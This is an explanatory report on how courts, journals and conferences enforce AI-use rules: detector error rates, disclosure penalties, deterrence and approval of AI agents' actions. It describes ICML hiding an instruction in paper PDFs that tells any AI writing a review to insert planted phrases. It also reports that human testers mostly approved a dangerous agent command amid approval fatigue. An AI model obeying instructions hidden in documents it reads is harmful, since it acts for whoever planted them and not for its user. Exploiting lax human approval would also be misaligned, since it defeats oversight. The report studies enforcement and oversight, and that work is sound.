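| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 36% of polished abstracts, 3% of new ones |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 62% of polished abstracts, 16% of new ones |

A detector's accuracy can also fall sharply when a new AI model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of one model's rewrites of abstracts but only 3.8% of the next model's, which used noticeably different vocabulary. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged one in eight human abstracts. An institution buying a detector should ask which AI models the supplier last tested it on, and when.

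### Whether detectors are biased against non-native writers

The dispute about bias began in 2023, when researchers tested seven widely used detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes this research, suggests that the detectors penalised writers with a limited range of expression. The essays that all seven detectors misclassified had especially predictable wording.

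Turnitin, which sells an AI detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

In newer research from outside the industry, Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have influenced them. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had submitted English test scores. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Since the older essays showed no such gap, international applicants probably did use AI more.

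Some AI detectors wrongly flag human writing far more often than others. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT's release. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. After professional editors corrected the English, the rate fell for some detectors, in one case from 17% to 8%, and rose for others, in one case from 20% to 27%. The study did not test commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the manuscripts.

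Applicants to a competitive master's programme may also write better English than many other non-native speakers. A university could test a detector by running it on 1,000 of its own students' essays from before November 2022 and comparing the false positive rates for native and non-native writers. This would identify a detector as poor as the worst ones in Park and colleagues' study, but it would not show whether people's writing has since become more like AI's.

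### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong depends on both the detector and how many people used AI. Suppose a journal runs a detector on 10,000 papers, and the detector catches 90% of the AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Papers written with AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
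| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% |

This problem gets worse as more authors comply with the disclosure rule. Even with the same detector and the same amount of AI use, each flag becomes much weaker evidence, because the journal doesn't need to test papers with declared AI use. If 1,800 of the 2,000 AI users declare it, the journal tests the other 8,200 papers. The detector flags 180 of the 200 undeclared AI papers and 80 of the 8,000 papers written without AI, so 31% of the flags are wrong.

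A lower false positive rate would help a great deal. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, there would be about two false flags in either row of the table. But they based that figure on a single error, and the true rate could be as high as 0.11%, which would mean about 11 false flags if 2% of papers used AI. Smaller tests leave the true rate even less certain. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector with a 1.5% false positive rate would have about a one in 20 chance of doing the same.

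### Polishing, drafting and ideas

Even a correct flag may not show that a declaration is false, because many rules exempt language editing and detectors often flag it. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of the older AI-polished abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. An author who wrote her own paper and used a chatbot to improve the English could therefore receive the same flag as one who had the chatbot write the whole paper.

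Whether a detector flags a text probably depends on how heavily the AI edited it. Karr and colleagues asked the AI to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which could go well beyond correcting grammar. NeurIPS tested Pangram on ten passages that AI had only proofread or lightly edited, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate, but the result suggests that detectors can leave lightly corrected text unflagged.

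*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that rules that ban AI use except for polishing cannot currently be enforced. A total ban is easier to check because any reliable evidence of AI use would show a violation. But it also forbids harmless help, so drafters may have to choose between a rule they can check and one they would want people to follow.

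Some rules apply more to ideas than to wording, such as NIH's ban on applications "substantially developed" by AI. Desai and colleagues asked AI models to judge separately who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. The hardest case was a text that a person wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas. On a small sample of these texts, leading models correctly identified the ideas as AI-generated between 30% and 98% of the time, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring highest. The texts were stories, so the result may not hold for grant applications or accountants' reports, but NIH could test this on proposals whose origins it knows.

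A person under suspicion also needs specific evidence to respond to. A plagiarism checker can show her the passage she supposedly copied, whereas a detector usually gives only a label and a score. AI models can explain their verdicts, but the explanations may be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before modern AI as evidence that a text was human. When Desai and colleagues changed the years in 190 texts to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on the wording changed, so the dates had rarely determined the verdicts.

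### Hidden markers at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used much more certain proof in 2026. It assigned each reviewer to either a conservative policy, which banned AI altogether, or a permissive one, which let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews but not to judge the papers. Nobody who had insisted on the permissive policy had to follow the ban.

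Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference checked compliance:

1. The organisers drew two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any AI system writing a review to include both phrases.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

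An honest reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organisers put the chance of even one false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban at one in 10,000. A text detector with a 0.02% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about ten of those reviews on average.

The search found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference removed those reviews. Authors had to supply a reviewer for each submission, so the conference also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have done nothing wrong, even though the proof concerned only the reviewers.

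The marker proved AI use in those reviews but could not measure how common AI use was. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two other measures for reviewers under the ban.

| Measure | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden marker | Found in 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |
| Pangram, on a sample | 48% of reviews not classed as human-written |

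The marker appears only if a reviewer gives the PDF to an AI system, the system follows the instruction, and the phrases end up in the review. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and then wrote the review herself would have broken the ban without leaving a marker. The organisers expected to catch mainly the most careless violations.

The survey counted any AI use, but it left out people the conference had already caught, and other rule-breakers may not have answered honestly. Pangram's figure includes reviews that mixed human and AI text, some of which may have been legitimate because the ban allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers. The true rate of violations is uncertain but was almost certainly many times 1.5%.

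### Whether the ban changed the reviews

ICML also tested the effect of its two policies. Among papers whose authors would accept either one, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them very slightly higher.

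The ban reduced AI use. Pangram classed 59% of the reviews of papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for papers left under the permissive policy. A rule can therefore change behaviour even if the institution can't catch most violations.

This also limits what the comparison shows about AI's effect on reviews. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.1 points, a 22-percentage-point difference in AI use would change the average by only about 0.02, which is too small for the experiment to detect. The results are fairly good evidence that switching policies would barely affect which papers ICML accepts, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a conference where nobody used AI.

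Reviewers broke the permissive policy too. In the survey, 36.5% of those under it admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the policy allowed. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025), the organisers had already accepted that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of this policy, and that allowing AI polishing would rule out some detection tools.

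Markers are useful only for documents that the institution hands out. NIH forbids its reviewers to use AI and could mark the applications it sends them, but a court can't mark an affidavit before the witness writes it.

### Rejecting papers with and without a detector

For its 2026 meeting, the machine learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of AI, both in the paper and on the submission form. In November 2025, it announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used detectors to choose papers for closer inspection, but promised to act only if a person found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims.

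In practice, ICLR mostly looked for invented references. Software compared each submission's references with databases and the web. It made many mistakes, such as flagging references to foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. So at least three people checked each flagged submission, and authors could appeal, according to ICLR (2026). The conference rejected 779 submissions (4%) for rule violations of all kinds, so the number that involved AI is unclear.

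An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check their work, but it doesn't prove that they used AI or that a statement about AI use was false. ICLR's approach therefore enforced accuracy better than disclosure, because an author who hid her AI use but checked every reference was unlikely to be caught.

ICLR was also cautious with its reviewers. It alerted the senior researchers in charge of a paper only if two detectors classed a review as entirely AI-generated, and left them to judge the review's quality. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false flags but misses more AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero gave the same label to only 392 of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated.

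NeurIPS relied on a detector much more heavily for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rule allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text, and authors had to state how they had used it. The conference rejected 178 submissions, about 18% of the total, normally without appeal:

- It rejected 77 because Pangram gave them a score of at least 90%.
- Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another rejected paper or several papers written alone.
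- The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had declared that they used no AI or had not declared anything.

The last group shows how an institution can use a declaration as evidence. A score of 50% is hard to reconcile with a statement that the author used no AI, though an author who declared copy-editing might be able to explain it. NeurIPS treated a missing declaration like a statement of no AI use, which seems harsher, because an author who overlooks a question hasn't lied.

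The conference had some grounds for trusting Pangram's scores, since none of 159 papers from another conference in 2022 scored 50% or more. NeurIPS therefore seems less likely to reject a paper written without AI than one whose author wrote a full draft, had AI rework it heavily and thought this counted as copy-editing. It admits that it often can't tell such authors from those who broke the rule.

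### Version histories, logs and provenance marks

For another 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, NeurIPS asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule. They had to provide an online version history showing the paper before the AI edits, right after the main ones, and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its changes.

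A paper's version history can help show whether AI supplied the arguments or only changed the wording, which detectors can't do. If the first version already contains every argument in the final paper, AI probably only changed the wording. If a 200-word outline becomes a 5,000-word paper in one step, the author has more to explain. She may have drafted the paper in another program, though, so a sudden jump isn't proof of AI use.

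Putting the burden of proof on authors is fair only if they know in advance what to keep. The NeurIPS policy required a statement about AI use but did not tell authors to save their drafts. An honest author who wrote in a program without a version history might have had nothing to send, although NeurIPS said it might consider equivalent evidence. The New South Wales rule for experts avoids this problem by telling them to keep records from the start.

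Prompt logs show more directly what someone asked an AI tool to do. The accountant's log could show whether she asked a chatbot to format a table or to decide which payments were fraudulent. But a user-supplied log may be incomplete, and an expert witness's log could contain confidential material that a court would have to protect.

An institution could instead provide the AI tool and keep the log itself, as several respondents to the ICML survey suggested. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS planned to record everything volunteer reviewers typed into an AI system and everything the system produced, with names replaced by random codes. Such a log is good evidence of how a reviewer used the tool, but it can't show that the reviewer didn't also use another chatbot. It can therefore confirm a disclosure but not a declaration of non-use.

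Provenance marks have a similar limit. An AI company can attach signed information to an image file to identify the tool that made the image, or build a statistical pattern into its chatbot's wording. A valid mark can be strong evidence that a particular tool produced the material, but a missing mark proves very little because many tools don't add one.

### Questioning the author

Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation alongside any detector score. Questioning the author can reveal things that the text doesn't. A barrister could give the accountant ten payments from the case and ask her to classify them using the method in her report. If she can't apply the method or explain why it makes sense, the judge has good reason to doubt her opinion.

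Questioning someone about her work, as in an interview with a grant applicant, is a good test of whether she understands it but a poor test of whether her declaration is true. If she can't explain the work, that doesn't prove she used AI, since a junior colleague might have done it. An honest person can also look evasive because of nerves, a fading memory or working in a second language.

Reading the text is a weak substitute for asking questions about it. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, admissions officers judged how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

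A court or journal may not need to settle whether someone used AI. In *Ayinde*, the High Court could criticise the barrister without deciding whether her false citations came from AI, because her conduct was serious either way.

### How much proof a penalty needs

Civil courts usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities, accepting a claim if it is more likely true than not. In the earlier example with 2% AI use, a flagged paper has a 65% chance of being AI-written, so an accusation based on the flag would meet that standard. Yet a journal that punished every flagged author would punish 98 people who had not used AI. A flag like that may justify asking for drafts, but it shouldn't be enough to end someone's career.

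| Method | What it can prove | Strength of the proof | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | AI wrote or reworked much of the text | Strong only if false flags are very rare; weak on how the author used AI | Cheap to run, but needs regular retesting |
| Planted marker | AI output reached a particular review | Close to certain | Preparing each document and checking matches |
| Version history or log | What happened in the recorded steps | Good if the records are complete | Authors' time and loss of privacy |
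| Questioning | Whether the author understands the work | Depends on the questions and the questioner | Experts' time |

By Desai and colleagues' figures, checking 10,000 documents of about 750 words each would cost roughly $270 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or $3,760 with Pangram. If two editors questioned each document's author for half an hour, it would take 10,000 hours of editors' time. Questioning only the 278 authors whom the detector flagged in the example would take 278 hours.

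If the journal checks only flagged authors, it learns nothing about false declarations that the detector misses. It could also tell all authors in advance to keep their drafts and logs, then ask for the records behind 100 randomly chosen declarations each year. If the records contradicted 12 of the 100, the journal could estimate that between about 7% and 20% of all declarations were false in ways that such records can reveal. Because these authors would be chosen at random, a request for records would not imply suspicion.

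## Estimating how much legitimate use a rule deters

If the accountant in the fraud claim decides that asking permission to use AI isn't worth the trouble and sorts the transactions by hand, nobody can tell from her drafts or logs that the rule deterred her.

Three deterrents might lead her to that decision. Complying takes effort, such as writing the application and saving her prompts. She may fear a sanction because she can't tell whether the rule covers her use. And the judge may trust her less for having used AI, which is a disclosure penalty. Each kind of rule creates a different mixture of these deterrents.

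| Rule | Effort | Fear of sanction | Disclosure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | None | Greatest near an unclear boundary | None for people who obey |
| Permission | Application, delay and often records | Needing approval without realising it | Yes, because applying reveals the use |
| Declaration of non-use | A signature | Signing something that proves false | None for people who can sign |
| Disclosure | A statement and records | Leaving something out | Yes |
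| Responsibility for the result | Checking the work | Errors, whatever caused them | None |

The remedies differ too. A shorter form saves effort but doesn't help an author who expects an editor to mark her down. A clearer definition reduces fear but may not help someone who can't wait three weeks for a decision.

Uncertainty about whether AI is allowed can deter people from using it even where there is no rule. In 2026, ICML gave no specific guidance on AI to its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews. Kim and colleagues asked area chairs who hadn't used AI why they hadn't. Of the 82 who answered, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether the conference allowed it.

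An author can avoid the disclosure penalty by working without AI or by using it and not disclosing it. Only working without AI is a chilling effect. In the cost model, it raises *k*, the share of uses that people abandon, while undisclosed use lowers *s*, the share of users who disclose.

### What people lose by disclosing

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on disclosing AI use, with more than 5,000 participants in total. Trust fell in every experiment, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI to grade. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Softer wording, such as saying AI had only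 proofread the text, did not prevent the drop.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann analysed written interviews and tested reactions to a described situation to find out why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Disclosure made people seem less committed and less authentic, and made their way of working seem less typical. This last effect should fade as AI use becomes normal, but people might still see AI as a way to avoid effort. In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade.

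These experiments measured trust in a person or a firm, but readers who can judge the work itself may pay less attention to a label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this on 1,455 members of an advisory panel at Duke University's health system, nearly all of them past or current patients. In late 2023, participants read replies to imagined questions about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers randomly attributed each reply to a human or to AI, or left it unattributed.

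On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors'. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. There was no sign that the label's effect depended on who actually wrote the reply, so with honest labels an AI reply should still score about 0.17 points higher than a human one. A hospital that gave up AI drafts to avoid the label would have left these participants slightly less satisfied. However, they were volunteers reading about imaginary problems, and real patients waiting for a cancer result might react more strongly.

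Other experiments have found even smaller effects. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an AI label did not reliably change readers' ratings of the same short stories. Readers did assume that the writer had spent much less time on a labeled story, and those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story. The study was not designed to detect a small penalty, so there may have been one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how much detail news articles give about AI use, and found that only some disclosures lowered readers' trust.

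### Labels on research papers

Authors mainly need to know whether a statement about AI lowers a reviewer's rating of their paper. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) knew of no study that had tested this on human reviewers by changing only the statement. In the nearest study they describe, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning experts three versions of an abstract, one written by people, one written by AI and one edited by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that the fully AI-written version scored lowest for quality and trust, but that disclosure ended speculation about who had written the text. Authors who stay silent may therefore also get lower ratings if readers already suspect AI.

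Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, since conferences increasingly use AI in reviewing. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI models rated the versions from 0 to 10, in 23,652 reviews. The table compares the ratings for each statement about AI use with those for a statement that the authors had used no AI. The ranges cover the averages for different models and ways of asking for a rating.

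| What the statement said AI had done | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Written code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helped with methods, analysis and editing | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Done all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 |

None of the changes in the first three rows was statistically significant. The fourth statement, about an AI research agent, significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six models. The last statement lowered the ratings from all six.

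Small drops in score can matter near an acceptance threshold. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers. Where the effect was significant, adding the agent statement to an accepted paper raised its chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than reviewing the paper again without the statement did.

Human reviewers may react differently from these models, and the experiment used only one wording for most levels of AI use. But if people respond as the models did, authors who disclose that AI polished their English would face little penalty. The penalty would fall mainly on authors who let AI run their experiments, whose disclosures editors need most.

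### Why silence usually pays

Economic theory suggests that honest people will disclose even when it makes them look bad, because silence makes them look worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can withhold information but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

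*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If disclosure takes no money or effort and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about what is withheld, so the salesman discloses everything.

Suppose an editor would give five authors trust scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if she knew how each had used AI. If all five stay silent, she gives each the average, 60. The first two authors gain by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 40. The third then gains by disclosing, and after that the fourth. Only the fifth stays silent, and the editor can infer that this author's score is 20, so in theory the journal wouldn't need a disclosure rule.

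Several of the premises fail for AI use:

- **The audience can trust what people say.** The author who deserves 100 gains little by writing "I used no AI" if anyone can write the same and nobody checks.
- **The sender has the information, and the audience knows it.** An author may not know that a co-author used a chatbot, or that her own software contains AI, so her silence can be innocent.
- **The audience thinks the worst of silence.** In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people withheld unfavourable information and that many recipients weren't suspicious enough unless they received repeated feedback. Cavalier and colleagues' patients also rated unlabelled messages about the same as those with a human label, which suggests that they assumed a person had written them.
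- **Everyone agrees on what looks good.** One editor may welcome AI-polished English and another may despise it. As the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests, it can be safer to say nothing if you don't know what your audience wants. The article also cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, so silence need not be a bad sign.

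The third failure probably matters most for journals. So few papers mention AI that an editor who assumed the worst whenever a paper didn't mention it would have to distrust nearly every author.

The effort of writing a statement is less of a problem for the theory. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that everyone may still disclose as long as the burden of disclosing never exceeds the value of what they reveal. A few minutes of typing is unlikely to outweigh the value of a paper that took a year, but a heavy penalty for disclosing might.

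A journal can change what a missing disclosure means by requiring one for every paper. ICLR requires a section on AI use for 2027. Of the 160 papers Leysen and colleagues read, none reported using no AI, and 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. An empty section would stand out among these papers, but readers might not notice a false one.

An author does seem to lose more trust if someone else exposes her AI use than if she discloses it, and Ober quotes Schilke as saying so. But if she hides it, she loses trust only if she is exposed. Suppose she would lose 16 points of trust by disclosing and 40 by being exposed. She would then lose less on average by hiding her AI use unless the chance of exposure was above 40%. If exposure also brought a publishing ban that raised the total loss to 320 points, she would lose less by disclosing whenever that chance was above 5%.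 However, a severe penalty also frightens honest authors who aren't sure what they have to disclose.

### The reasons authors give

Many authors seem to leave their AI use undisclosed for reasons other than fear. Yusuf and colleagues (2025) surveyed 777 researchers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi report that the possible reasons for not disclosing included judging for oneself that the use was appropriate and regarding AI use as normal.

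*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When writers had used AI with little intention, readers saw a greater need for disclosure but writers saw less. A writer who accepts a suggestion from her software may feel that she has done nothing worth mentioning.

*Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports a survey of 1,017 researchers in which one third had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing. In medicine, only 9% said they never did and 70% said they always did. These figures are hard to reconcile with the low disclosure rates on medical journals' forms, unless few of the papers submitted with those forms involved AI or respondents overstated how often they disclose. The results don't include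 respondents' reasons.

Avi Staiman, who says he has trained over 30,000 researchers to use AI responsibly, thinks fear is the main reason authors don't disclose that they used it. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that a paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and that one with a negative view of AI is enough to get it rejected. He also mentions unclear instructions, extra work, AI hidden inside ordinary software, confusion with plagiarism and weak enforcement. These are impressions from his courses, and he owns a company that sells services to authors. SciELO's *The transparency paradox when using generative AI in academic research* describes a vicious cycle in which stigma keeps people quiet, and the silence of respected researchers reinforces the stigma.

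A promise not to penalise disclosure could help authors who are afraid to disclose, but it would do little for those who think their use is too ordinary to mention. Those authors need to be asked a specific question about it.

### Who pays most

A researcher who writes English with difficulty may gain more from AI than a native speaker, so she loses more if a rule deters her from using it. Staiman expects authors with the least influence to have the strongest incentive to hide their AI use. His company is receiving many more requests to remove signs of AI from texts that authors wrote or translated with it. Some of these authors are evidently paying to conceal help that many journals would allow.

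Common expectations about disclosure may also put more of the burden on authors who are less fluent in English. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought it more necessary to disclose AI translation of a paper than AI editing for readability. Under a rule based on those views, a Brazilian biologist who writes in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate her paper would have to disclose it, while an American who has the same chatbot polish his prose might not. The difference is partly justified, since a translation can change the meaning in ways that an author with weak English can't spot. But the journal could ask her how she checked the translation.

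People without lawyers may lose even more from a permission rule. Guidance for English judges, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, acknowledges that chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive." Suppose a tenant facing eviction uses one to write her defence. If she needed permission first, she would have to learn about the rule and apply without the chatbot's help. A law firm could have a junior lawyer do the work instead.

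In its interim report, the council did not want to discourage these litigants from using AI, because it could improve their access to justice. It thought that a declaration might alert the court to possible errors, but that people might ignore the requirement. It reached no firm view. The warning would have limited value, because judges already know that they can't rely on unrepresented people's legal submissions as they rely on a lawyer's. The court would help the tenant and her landlord more by telling her where to look up the cases in her defence and asking whether she had done so.

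### How much use a ban prevented

ICML's 2026 experiment comes fairly close to measuring deterrence, although it tested a ban rather than a permission rule. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used AI, compared with 22.5% under the ban. If the groups were otherwise alike, the ban would have deterred about three-quarters of the reviewers who would otherwise have used AI. But many reviewers had chosen their policy, and some under the ban may have hidden their use.

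The randomised part of the experiment gives a much lower figure. Among reviewers whom ICML assigned to a policy at random, Pangram classed 51.8% of reviews under the ban as wholly or partly AI-written, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy. By that measure, the ban prevented about a fifth of AI use. This estimate may be too low, because Pangram can't detect when a reviewer used AI only to understand the paper.

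The survey also asked people why they hadn't used AI. Of the 609 reviewers who answered, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Many of them also gave other reasons, such as distrusting AI or wanting to form their own judgement, so some wouldn't have used it even without the policy.

The AI use that the ban deterred would probably have helped mainly by saving reviewers time, though the conference didn't measure their hours. About 76% of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and about the same share said it improved their reviews, but scores and acceptance decisions were almost the same under both policies.

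A permission rule could deter less legitimate use, since people can ask, or just as much, if applying takes longer than the task. Sydney would be a good place to test this, because experts there may write reports for both the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which requires leave to use AI, and the Federal Court, which doesn't. Researchers could compare the hours that the same accountants bill for similar reports in the two courts, and ask them anonymously whether the rule had made them drop plans to use AI.

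Some experts might not admit, even anonymously, to using AI without permission. Researchers could instead give 500 experts a list of four ordinary activities and ask only how many they had done. Another 500 would see the same list with "used AI in a report without the required permission" added. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.0, about 20% of the second group had probably used AI without permission, and nobody would have had to admit it individually. The margin of error would be wide, roughly 12 percentage points either way.

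### When deterrence is the aim

Supporters of a strict rule may reply that it is supposed to deter people. A court that bans AI from affidavits wants witnesses to stop using it for them, and a permission rule works if someone drops a dangerous plan before asking. Counting every abandoned use as a loss would therefore exaggerate the rule's harm.

A rule is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it stops. Suppose people plan 100 uses of AI, each worth £400 to them, and ten would cause harm. A rule that deters half of the 100 uses at random prevents five harmful uses and 45 harmless ones. People lose £20,000 in benefits, so the rule is worthwhile only if each harmful use would have caused more than £4,000 in harm.

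A rule works better if it mainly deters harmful uses, but none of the three deterrents does this reliably. Effort deters people who would save little time with AI, whether or not their planned use is risky. Fear mainly deters cautious people. The disclosure penalty deters people who care about their reputation and won't lie.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of a platform that requires creators to label AI content. When the AI is poor, the requirement mainly reduces its use without improving the content. When the AI is good, the loss of credibility and the cost of enforcement discourage efficient uses and reduce overall quality.

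A disclosure penalty can still be deserved. If the accountant can't say how many fraudulent payments her software missed, the judge should trust her analysis less. Leysen and colleagues object that their AI reviewers marked papers down without checking anything, and argue that a reviewer who has doubts should examine the evidence, code and data. An editor can often arrange such a check, but a judge who can't rerun the analysis may have to give it less weight.

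An institution could test its assessors by giving them identical work with and without a statement that AI had polished the prose. If the statement lowered the marks, the institution could have assessors score the work before reading the statement.

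## Governing AI agents: approval, records and incident reports

When a chatbot drafts an email, a lawyer can read it before deciding whether to send it. An AI agent can write the email, choose the attachment and send it without a human instruction at each step, so the other side may have the attachment before the lawyer finds out.

An agent may also take hundreds of steps in a day, so nobody can consider each one for as long as a judge considers an application for leave. Many steps, such as moving a meeting, are easy to undo, but it is hard to undo sending a client's file to the wrong firm.

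For agents, a permission rule requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, and a disclosure rule requires a record of the action afterwards. Unlike a disclosure to a court or journal, the record describes something that has already taken effect, so it can help people correct a mistake but can rarely prevent one. Standing permission for a class of actions falls between the two rules.

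### Five hundred actions a day

Suppose a law office uses an agent for routine work, and the agent takes 500 consequential actions a day. It reschedules meetings, updates case files, emails clients, files documents with courts and pays invoices. If each approval took one minute, a person would need 8 hours and 20 minutes a day to approve every action. The agent would also have to wait whenever that person was at lunch or asleep.

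Suppose 40 of the 500 actions are irreversible, mostly because they send information outside the office. The office could require approval for only those 40, or it could require no approval and read a random sample of the log, the record of what the agent did.

| Arrangement | Time per day | Irreversible mistakes | Reversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 500 actions | 8 hours 20 minutes | Reviewer can stop them | Reviewer can stop them |
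| Approve the 40 irreversible actions | 40 minutes | Reviewer can stop them | Continue until someone notices |
| Read 50 random log entries | 50 minutes | Found too late, if at all | 10% chance of finding each one |
| Approve the 40 and read 46 of the other 460 | 1 hour 26 minutes | Reviewer can stop them | 10% chance of finding each one |

Sampling is better at revealing a recurring fault than at stopping a particular mistake. If an agent takes 500 actions in a day and five are mistakes, a random sample of 50 has about a 41% chance of including at least one mistake. If the agent makes five mistakes every day, daily samples of that size have about a 93% chance of including at least one over a five-day week.

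The last arrangement seems the best of the four for this office, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly. Some reversible actions become irreversible if nobody notices them in time. The office can correct a wrong hearing date in its calendar only until the lawyer misses the hearing. Other actions are irreversible but harmless, such as an email confirming a lunch. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by how much damage they could do as well as by whether anyone can undo them. Sorting this way might cut the office's approvals from 40 to 15.

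### How carefully people approve

The table assumes that a reviewer who can stop a mistake will do so. Most of the evidence on this comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents widely. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

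Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this tendency to stop paying close attention after many approvals "approval fatigue".

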